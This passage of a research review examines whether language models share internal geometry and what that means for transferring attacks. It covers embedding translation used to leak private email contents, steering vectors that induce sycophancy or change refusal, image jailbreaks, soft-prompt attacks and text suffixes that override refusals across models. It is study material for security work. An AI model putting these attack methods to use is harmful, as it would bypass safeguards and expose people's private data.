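The theory of identical outputs suggests a possible reason. Output vectors directly determine token probabilities, so similar predictions constrain them in similar ways. Input vectors affect the probabilities only through many layers, which can compensate for a different arrangement. But the theorem allows any invertible linear map between the models' output vectors, and such a map can change cosines, so the theorem does not explain why the cosines between output vectors also match.

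The paper also finds local agreement. It describes each token's vector as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours, and most tokens had similar weights in different models of a family. Some tokens had nothing in common across models, possibly because they rarely occurred in training and kept their random starting vectors. The paper also reports that some steering vectors, which are added to hidden states to change a model's behaviour, worked in another model of the same family.

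### Family, data, tokenizer, size and depth

Models from one family are often not independent. Hu and colleagues note that the developers of Ministral 3 shrank a larger Mistral model and trained the smaller versions to imitate it, and that the Gemma 2 models in their study learned from a larger teacher model. High similarity within such a family may partly reflect copying. But models in the same family are not always similar, as the token embeddings of Gemma 2 show.

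Shared data is the hardest factor to separate from the rest. The six families' developers trained their models separately, on amounts of text ranging from 300 billion tokens for Pythia to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5, but their training data probably overlaps. None of these studies trained the same design on separate data, or different designs on identical data. Usama and Chang cite Li and others, who found that overlap in data and tasks is a cause of similarity.

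Hidden states can agree even when models use different tokenizers. Hu and colleagues compared such models by averaging the vectors of each word's pieces, and still found high scores between model families. It is unclear whether a shared tokenizer adds to the agreement. The token-embedding study doesn't test this, because it compares only models that share a tokenizer.

A model's size seems to matter less than its ability, at least for the way context moves words. Hu and colleagues compared 16 models with Qwen2.5-32B. CKA between displacements correlated at 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, but only at 0.31 with the number of parameters, which was not statistically significant. A second measure, of whether the same patterns across words account for most of the movement, correlated at 0.81 with ability and 0.67 with size.

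However, ability is hard to separate from other differences between the models. Five of the 16 models belong to the same family as the reference model, and the weakest include several from 2023, whose training data may differ more from that of Qwen2.5. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate ability from the quality of the training data.

Relative depth has a clearer effect. Layers in different models agree most when they are at a similar fraction of each model's depth, and agreement drops near the final layers. This partly fits the theory of shared hierarchies, which predicts the most agreement in middle layers.

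The evidence on architecture is less reliable. Usama and Chang suggest that removing a single head does more damage in models with ordinary multi-head attention than in those with grouped-query attention, where several heads share some of their calculations. But two of the four models they place in the ordinary group are Qwen2.5 models, which Hu and colleagues describe as using grouped-query attention.

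Models from different families agree substantially, though far from completely. The best estimate comes from Hu and colleagues, who found a debiased CKA above 0.7 for most pairs of models, using English words in a few fixed sentences and in Wikipedia passages. For whole prompts, Usama and Chang's average neighbour overlap of 0.435 on reasoning problems gives a rough lower limit. Only 10 of their 91 pairs come from the same family, so even if those 10 agreed perfectly, the other pairs would share about 36% of their neighbours on average, compared with 0.6% by chance. Some of that overlap probably reflects wording and length, because untrained networks share even more. None of these studies measured agreement on harmful requests, where differences in safety training could make models less alike.

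## Translating and transplanting representations between models

A translator takes one model's vector for a text and predicts the vector another model would produce for the same text. Researchers can compare the prediction with the true vector, or add it to the other model's hidden states and see whether the output changes. The prediction has to be right for each text, whereas a similarity score such as CKA summarizes how closely two models match across many texts. A few outliers or one dominant direction can raise CKA, but they can't help a translator distinguish between texts.

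A successful translation is stronger evidence of shared geometry when the translator is more restricted in how it can move vectors. An embedding often contains enough information to recover much of its text, so a large neural network could in principle reconstruct the text from one model's vector and then encode it as the other model would. Testing on new texts guards against overfitting, but this network would pass that test even if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways. Its success would show only that both vectors hold the same information. By contrast, a rotation works only if the two arrangements already have nearly the same shape.

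Withholding paired examples also makes the test harder. In the toy models, the three sentences form a triangle with sides of length 1, 4 and about 4.1. Someone given the rotated model's vectors without labels could still identify the kitten sentence, because it lies where the sides of length 1 and 4 meet. If the triangle were equilateral, the corners would be indistinguishable. A translator that learns without pairs has to match the two sets of vectors by their shape in this way.

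### How vec2vec works

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, which translates embeddings from one text-embedding model to another without paired examples. They trained each translator on two million short passages from a collection of user questions and Wikipedia answers. One model embedded the first million passages and the other the second million, so no passage had a vector from both.

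The translator is a set of small neural networks. Each embedding model has an input adapter, which converts its vectors to a common format called the latent space, and an output adapter, which converts vectors from the latent space to the model's own format. A vector being translated passes through the source model's input adapter, a shared network that processes vectors from both models, and the target model's output adapter.

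Training combines four penalties:

- **Adversarial loss.** Other networks try to tell translated vectors from real ones, and to tell the two models' vectors apart in the latent space. The translator pays a penalty when they succeed.
- **Reconstruction loss.** A vector that goes through its own model's input and output adapters should come back unchanged.
- **Cycle consistency.** A vector translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started.
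- **Vector space preservation.** The dot products between translated vectors should be consistent with those in the target space.

The first three penalties are not enough to determine the right translation. A translator could swap texts about cats with texts about banks when translating, then swap them back when translating back. If the two groups were the same size, the translated set could still look realistic as a whole. The fourth penalty discourages such swaps when they disturb the relations between texts, and it relies most directly on shared geometry.

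### Results, baselines and failures

Jha and colleagues tested a translator by comparing each translated vector with the true vectors of 8,192 texts. Top-1 accuracy is how often the correct vector was the closest, and mean rank is the correct vector's average position when the true vectors are ordered by closeness. Chance would give a mean rank of about 4,096. One baseline left the vectors untranslated. Another used optimal transport, which matches one whole set of points to another, and had an easier task because both of its sets came from the same texts.

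| Source and target | vec2vec cosine | vec2vec top-1 | vec2vec mean rank | Untranslated top-1 | Optimal transport cosine | Optimal transport top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| granite to gtr | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 | 0% | 0.70 | 0% |
| gtr to e5 | 0.83 | 84% | 2.9 | 0% | 0.83 | 0% |
| e5 to gtr | 0.74 | 82% | 2.6 | 0% | 0.70 | 0% |
| gte to stella | 0.89 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% | 0.71 | 100% |
| CLIP to granite | 0.74 | 72% | 4.5 | – | 0.69 | 0% |
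| gte to CLIP | 0.62 | 0% | 3,233 | – | 0.76 | 0% |

Across the 20 directed pairs of five text-only models, top-1 accuracy ranged from 82% to 100% and cosines from 0.74 to 0.92. (The paper's introduction gives a maximum cosine of 0.96, but the highest in its results is 0.92.) Six of the 20 pairs are weak evidence because they involve only gte, e5 and stella, which all build on BERT, an older language model. Matching these models' vectors without any translation is already 99% to 100% accurate, probably because they inherited BERT's coordinates. The other 14 pairs are stronger evidence, since both baselines found almost no correct matches there.

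The row for gtr and e5 shows why cosine is a poor measure of success. Both methods reached a cosine of 0.83, but vec2vec identified 84% of the texts and optimal transport identified almost none. Optimal transport produces weighted averages of target vectors, and these averages have a high cosine with nearly every vector because the space is anisotropic.

Translation worked less well with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Accuracy never exceeded 1% in either direction between CLIP and gte or e5. A difference in model size was less of an obstacle. Between gte and a Qwen model with 37 times as many parameters, top-1 accuracy was 92% in one direction and 88% in the other, though with only 1,024 candidates.

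Training was also unreliable. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs for each pair of models. When they trained 15 translators between two related models, 14 reached 80% accuracy within a fixed number of passes through the data, compared with only 3 of 15 between unrelated models. For one pair, accuracy fell from 91% to 0% when they removed any one of vector space preservation, cycle consistency, or the adversarial loss on the latent space. Each part may be essential, but because training is unreliable, some of those runs might have failed anyway.

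The translators worked well on tweets, which differ a lot from Wikipedia text. Accuracy was above 85% for all but two of the 20 model pairs, with 800 candidates to choose from. Medical records were much harder, and accuracy between models with different backbones ranged from 1% to 60%. From granite to gte, accuracy fell from 95% on Wikipedia text to 8% on medical records, although the cosine similarity fell only from 0.87 to 0.85. Medical records probably resemble one another closely, so a translated vector can be close to the correct record but closer still to others. The correct record ranked 346th on average, within the top 5%. Translation sometimes made the results worse. From gte to e5, translated vectors matched 54% of the medical records correctly, compared with 98% for untranslated vectors.

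### A simpler map

Because vec2vec uses flexible networks, its success doesn't show how similar the two models' arrangements of vectors are. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) tests whether a map close to a rotation is enough to translate between them. The method groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters and matches the clusters across models by comparing how similar each one is to the others in its own model. It then describes each text by its similarity to the matched cluster centres, uses these descriptions to find rough counterparts in the other model, and fits a rotation to the resulting pairs. Repeating the matching and fitting improves the map. The final map is a weighted average of rotations, so it can differ slightly from an exact rotation.

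On the same 20 pairs of models, Dar's method reached a top-1 accuracy of 96% to 100%, and its mean rank never exceeded 1.10. A run took less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec needed one to seven days on a GPU. Dar took the vec2vec figures from the original paper and used a different sample of the same collection, so small differences between the methods mean little. Dar's method was weakest on the pair gtr and gte, where some runs stopped at about 90% accuracy.

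These results are good evidence that the text-embedding models share geometry approximately up to a rotation. The argument from co-occurrence predicts this for models trained contrastively, as e5 and gte were. But the match is loose. After centring, the average cosine between translated and true vectors was only 0.49 to 0.71, and a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Translations can be that far off and still identify the text, because the other candidates are usually farther away. Dar did not test CLIP or medical records, where many of the vec2vec translators failed because the other candidates were closer.

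Neither paper compares its method with a map fitted on paired texts, so it is unclear how much the lack of pairs reduces accuracy. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, methods without pairs have performed worse than fully supervised ones at matching speech to text.

### What translated embeddings reveal

Many companies store documents as embeddings to search them by meaning. Someone who steals only the embeddings can extract information about the documents, even without access to the model that made them, by translating the embeddings into the space of a known model and then using existing tools.

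Jha and colleagues tried this in two ways. First, they looked for the topic or medical condition closest to each translated vector. They identified a correct topic for 24% to 38% of tweets, about the same as when a single known model embedded both the tweets and the topics. For medical records, they counted a success if any of the ten closest conditions, out of 2,673, was correct. Between models with different backbones, they succeeded for 9% to 36% of records, compared with 3% to 20% without translation and at least 76% when one known model embedded everything. Second, they used an existing method to reconstruct text from the translated vectors. For some pairs of models, GPT-4o judged that the reconstructions of up to 80% of 50 company emails leaked information, such as names and financial details. GPT-4o counted any leak, however small, so the figure does not mean that 80% of the emails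 became readable.

This attack depends on shared geometry. The attacker has no paired texts, so the method must use the resemblance between the two sets of vectors to translate between them. It would fail if the models arranged texts in unrelated shapes. A jailbreak needs no such translation, because both models accept the same text. The leakage results therefore show that shared geometry can create a security risk, but they are not evidence that it makes jailbreaks transfer.

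### Reusing steering vectors

Moving a steering vector from one model to another tests whether adding the vector to the second model's hidden states changes that model's behaviour as intended, not only whether the two models hold similar information.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* describes a simple method for transferring steering vectors between models that share a tokenizer. The researchers fitted a linear map between the models' output vectors for 100,000 shared tokens, far more than the number of dimensions, and then applied it to steering vectors from the middle layers. A map fitted to output vectors isn't guaranteed to suit earlier layers. One reason it might is that each transformer layer adds its result to the existing hidden state, so part of any added direction survives to the end.

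Within the Llama 3 family, the paper transferred vectors for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, and measured how often the target model chose the answer that showed the behaviour. Within the GPT-2 family, it used transferred vectors to reduce toxic text. In most cases, a transferred vector had an effect similar to that of the target's own vector. The charts compare transferred vectors with the target's own vectors and with no steering, but not with random vectors, and the paper gives no failure rate. Its refusal example also has little to do with jailbreaks, because the question is whether there is a God, and declining to state a belief counts as refusal.

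Steering vectors can also transfer between model families. In a single example, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) moved a vector for sycophancy from a Llama model to a Qwen model through a dictionary of features learned jointly from both, and Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) fitted maps between models on images of neutral faces, then used them to transfer vectors for six emotions. For pairs that included Ministral-3, cosines with the target model's own vectors were near zero before mapping and 0.64 to 0.72 afterwards, and steering worked in both directions. Maps fitted on 3,000 ordinary photographs also worked. With emotion vectors derived from text, the mapped cosines were only 0.18 to 0.29, but steering still succeeded. Successful steering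 therefore doesn't imply that a mapped vector closely matches the target model's own.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the directions that best predict a property from hidden states differ from those that steer best. So a map between models that transfers classifiers well might transfer steering vectors badly, and each needs its own test.

### Rotating words into a vision-language model

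Most similarity scores compare the hidden states that inputs produce. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared what models do with those states. For each word, they found the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. They measured how small changes to a hidden state alter the final one, and averaged the results over many texts in a table J. If u is the word's output vector, the word's direction at the earlier layer is

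v = Jᵀu

In the late layers of 23 base language models from five families, these directions for 1,456 words had an average debiased CKA of 0.78 between families, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. Much of this agreement comes from the output vectors, which score 0.64 on their own. Replacing the trained layers of ten models with random ones while keeping the output vectors gave a score of 0.57, so training the layers also contributes to the agreement.

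Next, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the directions for 300 others between model families. At middle layers, adding a carried direction put the intended word first among 2,500 candidates 95.5% of the time, compared with 98.2% for the receiving model's own direction. They also compared the directions' effects on other words, since pushing a model towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". These side effects had a rank correlation of 0.78 between the carried directions and the receiving model's own. The best linear map reached 0.85, and a rotation fitted on shuffled words showed no positive correlation.

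The same approach worked between text and images. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, divides a picture into small patches and answers questions about it. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on 1,446 words that excluded the test objects. They then subtracted a language model's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to every patch of a dog photo. Qwen3-VL reported an elephant. The table gives the results for 24 pairs of objects, with directions from four language models. They chose the strength of the edit separately for the rotation and the linear map, using other objects.

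| Source of the added vector | Share of tests in which Qwen3-VL named the new object |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL's own directions | 99% |
| Language model, by rotation | 87% |
| Language model, by best linear map | 84% |
| GloVe word vectors, by rotation | 51% |

The rotation's lead over the linear map depends on those strengths. At the lower strength, which suited the linear map, the rotation led by 85% to 72%. The word co-occurrence captured by GloVe was enough to change the answer in half the tests. A rotation of the language models' directions limited to 300 dimensions, the same number as GloVe, still reached 74%, so the models share more than GloVe captures.

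In another test, the picture showed a dog in each half, and the researchers changed the patches in only one half. Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half alone 92% of the time, and never did so with a rotation fitted on shuffled words. But part of the effect is a push towards a word, whatever the image contains. When the researchers added the vector to photos of unrelated objects, plain grey images and blank inputs, Qwen3-VL still named the new object in 38%, 26% and 32% of cases.

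Vision-language models learn from images paired with text, and this training could itself have aligned the two. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 image classifiers that had never seen text. All 437 pairings with language models showed some transfer in both directions, but the effects were only 20% to 23% as large as those of the receiving model's own vectors. About two thirds of the rise for a target class also appeared in related classes. Image models trained without labels agreed with language models less than a baseline with random layers did, even after the researchers added a simple classifier to give them outputs.

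### Why a rotation might be enough

The theorem about identical outputs allows any invertible linear map, so it is surprising that a rotation does almost as well. Murphy and Brostow point to normalization as the reason. This step rescales each hidden state to a standard length before the next layer uses it. For example, it leaves the hidden states (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged and turns (1, 1) into (0.71, 0.71). If the second coordinate is multiplied by ten beforehand, the first two still become (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the third becomes about (0.10, 1.00). A later linear step that keeps the first two correct must leave every vector unchanged, so it cannot turn the third back into (0.71, 0.71). A rotation avoids this problem because it preserves lengths. The stretched toy model could keep its outputs only because it had no normalization.

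This argument accounts for the angles within a single model. Murphy and Brostow acknowledge that it does not explain why two models trained separately should have similar angles. They suggest that both models may recover the same relations among concepts, as the Platonic hypothesis holds, but they do not test this.

### Paired data, model families and fitted maps

All of these methods require a fitted or learned connection between the models. They differ in how much help the researchers gave it.

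| Method | Paired data | Tested across families | Connection between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec (Jha and colleagues) | None | Yes | Neural networks |
| mini-vec2vec (Dar) | None | Yes | Nearly a rotation |
| Steering in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* | Shared tokens | No | Linear map |
| Steering in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* | Shared texts | Yes | Learned dictionary |
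| Steering in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* | Shared images | Yes | Fitted map |
| Word directions (Murphy and Brostow) | Shared words or class names | Yes | Rotation |

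## Controlled attacks on inputs and on internal vectors

Murphy and Brostow first fitted a rotation between two models, which let them make a direction from one work in the other. Gupta and colleagues wanted to explain why one kind of jailbreak had failed to transfer, so they studied attacks that use no such map. In these representation-space attacks, the attacker finds a change that works on one model's internal vectors and adds the same numbers to another model's vectors. They compared these with data-space attacks, which change the input, in image classifiers, language models and vision-language models.

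### Image jailbreaks that failed to transfer

Many vision-language models (VLMs) have three parts. A vision encoder turns a picture into vectors, a projector converts these into vectors that a language model can take in alongside its token embeddings, and the language model writes the answer. An attacker can alter a picture so that the model answers harmful requests sent with it. Altered pictures transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks transfer between language models, so one might expect altered pictures to transfer between VLMs too.

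In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025) tested more than 40 open VLMs and found almost no transfer of image jailbreaks between them. They designed each image to work with many different requests, and used Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the answers were. Every image worked on the models it was optimized against.

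| Target model | Transfer of the image jailbreak |
|---|---|
| A different VLM, after an attack on one model | Little or none |
| A different VLM, after an attack on eight models at once | None |
| Same starting weights as the source, extra training data | Partial: the score rose from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source |
| Same starting weights, training in two stages instead of one | None |
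| Later checkpoints of the source model | Partial, and weaker after more training |

Sharing a vision encoder or language model with the source did not make a target more vulnerable, and safety training of the language model made no difference either. Breaking eight models at once took about as many steps as breaking one, but the resulting image had no effect on any model outside the group. Transfer to a particular target improved when the researchers attacked a larger group of models that closely resembled it. Schaeffer and colleagues say they mostly failed to find transferable image jailbreaks despite serious effort, but they do not claim that such jailbreaks are impossible. According to Gupta and colleagues, Rando and others also found poor transfer in 2024 between several VLMs with a different design, which processes images and text together from the start.

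### Two models that compute the same function

The proposed explanation starts from a simple mathematical case. A source model turns an input x into an internal vector φ(x), then takes the dot product with a fixed readout vector w to get a single number:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

In a jailbreak, this number could stand for how strongly the model leans towards answering a harmful request. A target model has the internal vectors Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and the readout vector Qᵀw. Its output is

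(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two models therefore give the same output for every input. If an attacker changes the input from x to x + δ, both outputs become w · φ(x + δ), whatever Q is, so data-space attacks transfer perfectly.

Now suppose the attacker adds δ to the internal vector instead. The source's output becomes w · φ(x) + w · δ. The target's becomes

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = w · φ(x) + w · (Qδ)

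The attack has the same effect on both models only if w · (Qδ) = w · δ. This holds for every δ only if Qᵀw = w, which means that the two models have the same readout vector. The paper gives Qᵀw = w as the condition for any attack, but a single δ can satisfy the first equation without it. Even when Qᵀw = w, Q can rearrange the internal vectors in any way that leaves their components along w unchanged, so they don't have to match in full.

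The toy models from the start of the report show how an attack on internal vectors can fail to transfer. The first model outputs the sum of its two coordinates, so its readout vector is (1, 1), and adding (1, 1) to any of its internal vectors raises the output by 2. The rotated model gives the same outputs with the readout vector (−1, 1), so adding (1, 1) to its internal vectors changes the output by −1 + 1 = 0. An attacker who knew about the quarter turn could add (−1, 1) instead and raise the output by 2.

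Gupta and colleagues also calculate what happens when Q is a random rotation. If the attacker can only add a vector of limited length, the strongest choice points along w. The transfer ratio R, which is the effect on the target divided by the effect on the source, is then

R = w · (Qw) / ‖w‖²

This is the cosine between w and a randomly rotated copy of it, which is usually close to zero in high dimensions. It is negative half the time, and the attack then pushes the target in the wrong direction. Its average absolute value in H dimensions is about √(2/(πH)), or 0.012 when H is 4,096, so the effect on the target is typically about 1% of the effect on the source.

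The paper says the harm falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, H, but its formulas show this only for the chance that the ratio R is large. In 4,096 dimensions, the chance that R exceeds 0.1 in either direction is less than three in a billion. The average size of R falls much more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of H. It is about 0.1 in 64 dimensions and an eighth of that in 4,096.

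### Full transfer with different neighbours

Q can also stretch the internal vectors and so change which inputs are neighbours. Suppose the source maps three inputs to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), and its readout vector is (1, 1). The target multiplies the first coordinate by ten and divides the first entry of the readout vector by ten.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Internal vectors | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) | (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 2) |
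| Readout vector | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Outputs | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Distances from the first input to the others | 1 and 2 | 10 and 2 |
| Nearest neighbour of the first input | The second input | The third input |

The linear CKA between the two sets of vectors is only 0.49, but the outputs are always the same, so every text attack transfers fully.

In this example, how well an internal attack transfers depends on its direction. Adding (0, 1) raises the output by 1 in both models, even though their readout vectors differ. Adding (1, 0) raises it by 1 in the source but by only 0.1 in the target. The strongest attack of a given length on the source points along (1, 1) and has a transfer ratio of 0.55. Stretching therefore weakens this attack's effect on the target, whereas the quarter turn removed it completely.

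The theory does not predict how well text attacks should transfer between separately trained models, whose outputs are never identical. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks can differ by more than a random rotation and suggest that a fuller theory would account for differences in starting weights and in the order of training data.

### Image classifiers with different random seeds

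In the experiment closest to this theory, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of the same design to about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, varying only the random seed. For each attack, they took 20 pictures from one class and looked for a single change that would make a network assign all of them to a different target class. They added the change either to the pixels or to the activations at one of four layers. An attack counted as a success on another network only if that network also output the target class.

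Pixel changes worked about as well on the other networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Changes to activations succeeded on the attacked networks but rarely on the others. Allowing larger changes strengthened the attack on the attacked networks but did not improve transfer, and neither did attacking up to seven networks at once. The main exception was the earliest of the four layers, where some attacks transferred partially. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks' representations have not yet diverged much at that depth.

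These networks had the same design, the same data and nearly the same accuracy, but they did not have the same coordinates. A new random seed can assign the same features to different neurons, so adding a given number to a given neuron has a different effect in each network. The networks probably still shared geometry in a looser sense, as Kornblith and colleagues' image networks did.

### Learned prompts in language models

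For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors placed before the token embeddings of a user's request. These vectors can contain any numbers, whereas those in an ordinary prompt must come from the model's list of token embeddings. A soft prompt therefore need not correspond to any words, and a user cannot type it into a chat window.

A soft prompt fits another model only if both use vectors of the same length. Gupta and colleagues therefore sorted eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families into three groups, with vectors of 2,048, 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions. They attacked each model five times, then tested the resulting soft prompts on the other models in its group, with harmful requests they had not used to build the attack. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and helpfulness.

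The soft prompts rarely made the other models' answers more harmful. They were also unreliable on the models they came from, where some had little effect. Gupta and colleagues treat this instability as a limit on their conclusions, because an attack that fails on its source model can't be used to test transfer. Their evidence comes from the attempts that worked on the source model but failed on others.

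The language model experiment includes no text attack for comparison. The paper instead cites Zou and colleagues' text suffixes, which it says increased harmfulness by around 24% on four commercial models. Those suffixes came from a different source model and search method, so they are not a matched control. Rotated axes also may not be the only reason the soft prompts failed, because models differ in the typical size of their vectors too.

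In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved a copy every 200 training steps, up to 800. This gave 13 models, presumably the starting model and four checkpoints from each run. This time, soft prompts transferred consistently, between checkpoints of the same run and between runs on different data. Many worked as well on another checkpoint as on the one the researchers had attacked.

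### High CKA without shared coordinates

To see whether geometry could explain the difference, Gupta and colleagues ran 100 passages of web text through the models and compared their hidden states. They measured similarity with CKA and with the average cosine between the two models' vectors for the same passage, without fitting a map between the vectors first. The last row of the table adds the rotated toy model, for which the figures are exact.

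| Pair of models | Average cosine | CKA | Transfer of internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from one model | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Consistent |
| Developed independently | Below 0.05 | About 0.4 to 0.99 | Rare |
| Toy model and its quarter turn | 0 | 1 | None for the strongest attack |

Some independent pairs scored almost as high on CKA as the fine-tuned pairs, yet soft prompts did not transfer reliably between independent models. CKA ignores rotation, so two models can have a perfect CKA score without having the same axes. Raw cosine is more relevant here because it depends on the axes, as does an attack that copies numbers from one model to another.

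The high CKA scores are weak evidence that the independent models shared geometry. With only 100 inputs, unrelated random vectors in 4,096 dimensions score about 0.98 on plain CKA, though the baseline for real hidden states is usually lower. The formula in the paper also omits the centring step. If the calculation did too, any offset common to a model's vectors would raise the scores further. The paper's comparison therefore shows only that a high reported CKA does not guarantee transfer. The mathematics supports the stronger claim that attacks on internal vectors can fail to transfer even between models with identical geometry.

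Anisotropy, the tendency of a model's embeddings to share a common direction, makes the cosines between checkpoints harder to interpret. If fine-tuning preserves that direction, the cosine could exceed 0.9 even when the two checkpoints embed different passages. Such a cosine would still indicate that the checkpoints share axes, but not that they represent each passage similarly.

Fine-tuned checkpoints share nearly the same weights as well as the same coordinates, so they process a soft prompt in nearly the same way. A cleaner test would reorder the dimensions of a single model's hidden states and reorder its weights to match. The reordered copy would give the same output for any text, so text attacks would transfer perfectly, but the theory predicts that soft prompts would mostly fail. Gupta and colleagues mention random permutations of weights as a possible defence but did not test them.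 This defence would not stop ordinary text jailbreaks.

They also speculate that if models are converging, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds, one internal attack might eventually work on all of them. Their own theory casts doubt on this, because convergence in distances and neighbours would not give the models the same axes. Murphy and Brostow's results suggest that a fitted rotation might restore some of the attack's effect, but the soft prompt experiments did not include one. Anyone able to insert vectors into a target model could usually attack it directly.

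### Text and images in vision-language models

VLMs allow a closer comparison of the two kinds of attack. Gupta and colleagues used 16 VLMs from Prismatic, the suite that also supplied most of the models in the image jailbreak study. They built text suffixes against two VLMs at a time and tested them on the other 14, with no image input in either step.

The researchers attacked eight pairs, and each produced suffixes that transferred to some other VLMs. A single suffix's success rate could range from 0% on one target to 100% on another. Transfer seemed stronger when the source and target shared an underlying language model, while the choice of vision encoder made little or no difference. Some successful suffixes led to harmful answers that did not resemble the wording the researchers had optimized for. The researchers take this as a sign that the suffixes override a model's refusals in general,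 rather than only forcing a compliant first word.

These VLMs were given no images, so they were in effect acting as language models, and several were variants of the same one. Some of the transfer is therefore between closely related models. But sharing a language model had not helped Schaeffer and colleagues' image jailbreaks transfer, so similarity between the models cannot by itself explain the difference between text and image attacks.

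Gupta and colleagues next tried to find the stage at which images become incompatible. They passed 100 photographs through the VLMs and compared the vectors between models with the same number of dimensions. Just after the projector, cosine similarity was low for every pair, although CKA was high within some groups. At the final layer, cosine similarity was high between VLMs with the same language model, and CKA was perfect in every comparison. They conclude that each projector maps images to vectors differently and that the language models then realign those vectors.

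The final-layer scores may not support that conclusion. The vectors came from what the paper calls the CLS token, which is usually a marker at the start of the input. If it was also the first token here, its vector could not depend on the image after it. All the photographs would then have the same vector within each model, and CKA without centring would be exactly 1 regardless of how the models processed images.

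A further experiment gives better evidence that the projector matters. The researchers bypassed the vision encoder and projector and optimized the vectors that enter the language model, so the resulting attacks are not images that someone could upload. These attacks did transfer to other VLMs, even though ordinary images have dissimilar vectors at that point. This fits the condition on Q, which depends on how the rest of the model processes a vector, not on which vectors images normally produce.

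Gupta and colleagues therefore class images as representation-space attacks on VLMs, even though an attacker supplies them as inputs. They argue that text is the language model's native data, while an image acts more like a disturbance of its activations. This classification is open to question, because unrelated internal coordinates are not enough to stop an attack from transferring. If two VLMs computed the same function from pixels to answers, an altered picture would transfer perfectly between them, however different their projectors. Image classifiers also convert pixels into internal vectors with unrelated axes, yet pixel attacks transferred well between them. So the transfer failure in VLMs means that the models respond differently to the altered pictures, and mismatched projectors are a plausible cause.

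Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have found image attacks that do transfer between VLMs. Those attacks made meaningful changes to the picture, aimed for toxic text in general, or targeted one request, whereas the failed ones had to make a model comply with any harmful request. Nobody has established which of these differences matters. The experiments also covered only VLMs that connect a separate vision encoder to a language model. The proposed explanation remains a conjecture for the models that Rando and others studied.

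The 2025 version of the paper calls geometric alignment one sufficient condition for the transfer of internal attacks and allows that there may be others. The abstract of the revised version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), calls it "the deciding mechanism" and reports that aligning models' representation spaces "restores transfer" for both image jailbreaks and internal attacks on language models. The revised version also replaces the classifiers trained on small photographs with classifiers for ImageNet, a larger and more varied collection. The program of ICLR's April 2026 workshop *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* lists the revised paper as a spotlight talk. The 2025 experiments support the more cautious wording, because the language models that exchanged soft prompts had almost the same weights as well as the same coordinates.

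## Does similarity predict which attacks transfer?

A text jailbreak can transfer between models that do not share coordinates, but it might transfer more readily between models that arrange inputs similarly. Theory does not settle this for separately trained models, so researchers have measured many pairs of models to see whether similarity correlates with attack transfer. Angell and colleagues found a loose positive correlation. Wertheizer and colleagues found a strong positive correlation within model families but a negative one between families.

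### Twenty models and ten thousand attacks

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight chat models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters: seven from the Llama 3 series, seven Gemma models and six Qwen2.5 models. They applied 33 existing jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, producing 10,329 attacks. Each model answered every attack ten times, and a second language model judged the roughly two million answers.

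They measured similarity separately, by comparing the models' 100 nearest neighbours for each of 10,000 harmless instructions. Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2.5 14B, for example, had an intersection over union of 0.28, so they shared about 44% of their neighbours, compared with 1% by chance. Few pairs scored above 0.5.

At a talk on this work in February 2026, an audience member questioned the use of harmless prompts. They argued that a Llama model would have almost the same hidden states on such prompts just before and just after its refusal training, but would refuse very different requests. Angell (2026), who gave the talk, replied that harmless prompts make the test harder to pass, so a correlation found with them is a stronger result. He accepted that one could construct counterexamples. The objection still matters because the changes from safety training may determine whether a jailbreak works.

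### A score for ranking attacks

The study measures transfer by how well an attack's strength on the source model predicts whether it succeeds on the target, not by how often attacks succeed. An attack's strength is its average score over ten answers from the source, and it succeeds if the best of the target's ten answers scores above a threshold. This measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that failed, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 1 means that every attack that succeeded was stronger on the source than every attack that failed, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

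The table shows four invented attacks and three possible targets.

| | Strength on the source | Target A | Target B | Target C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attack | 0.9 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
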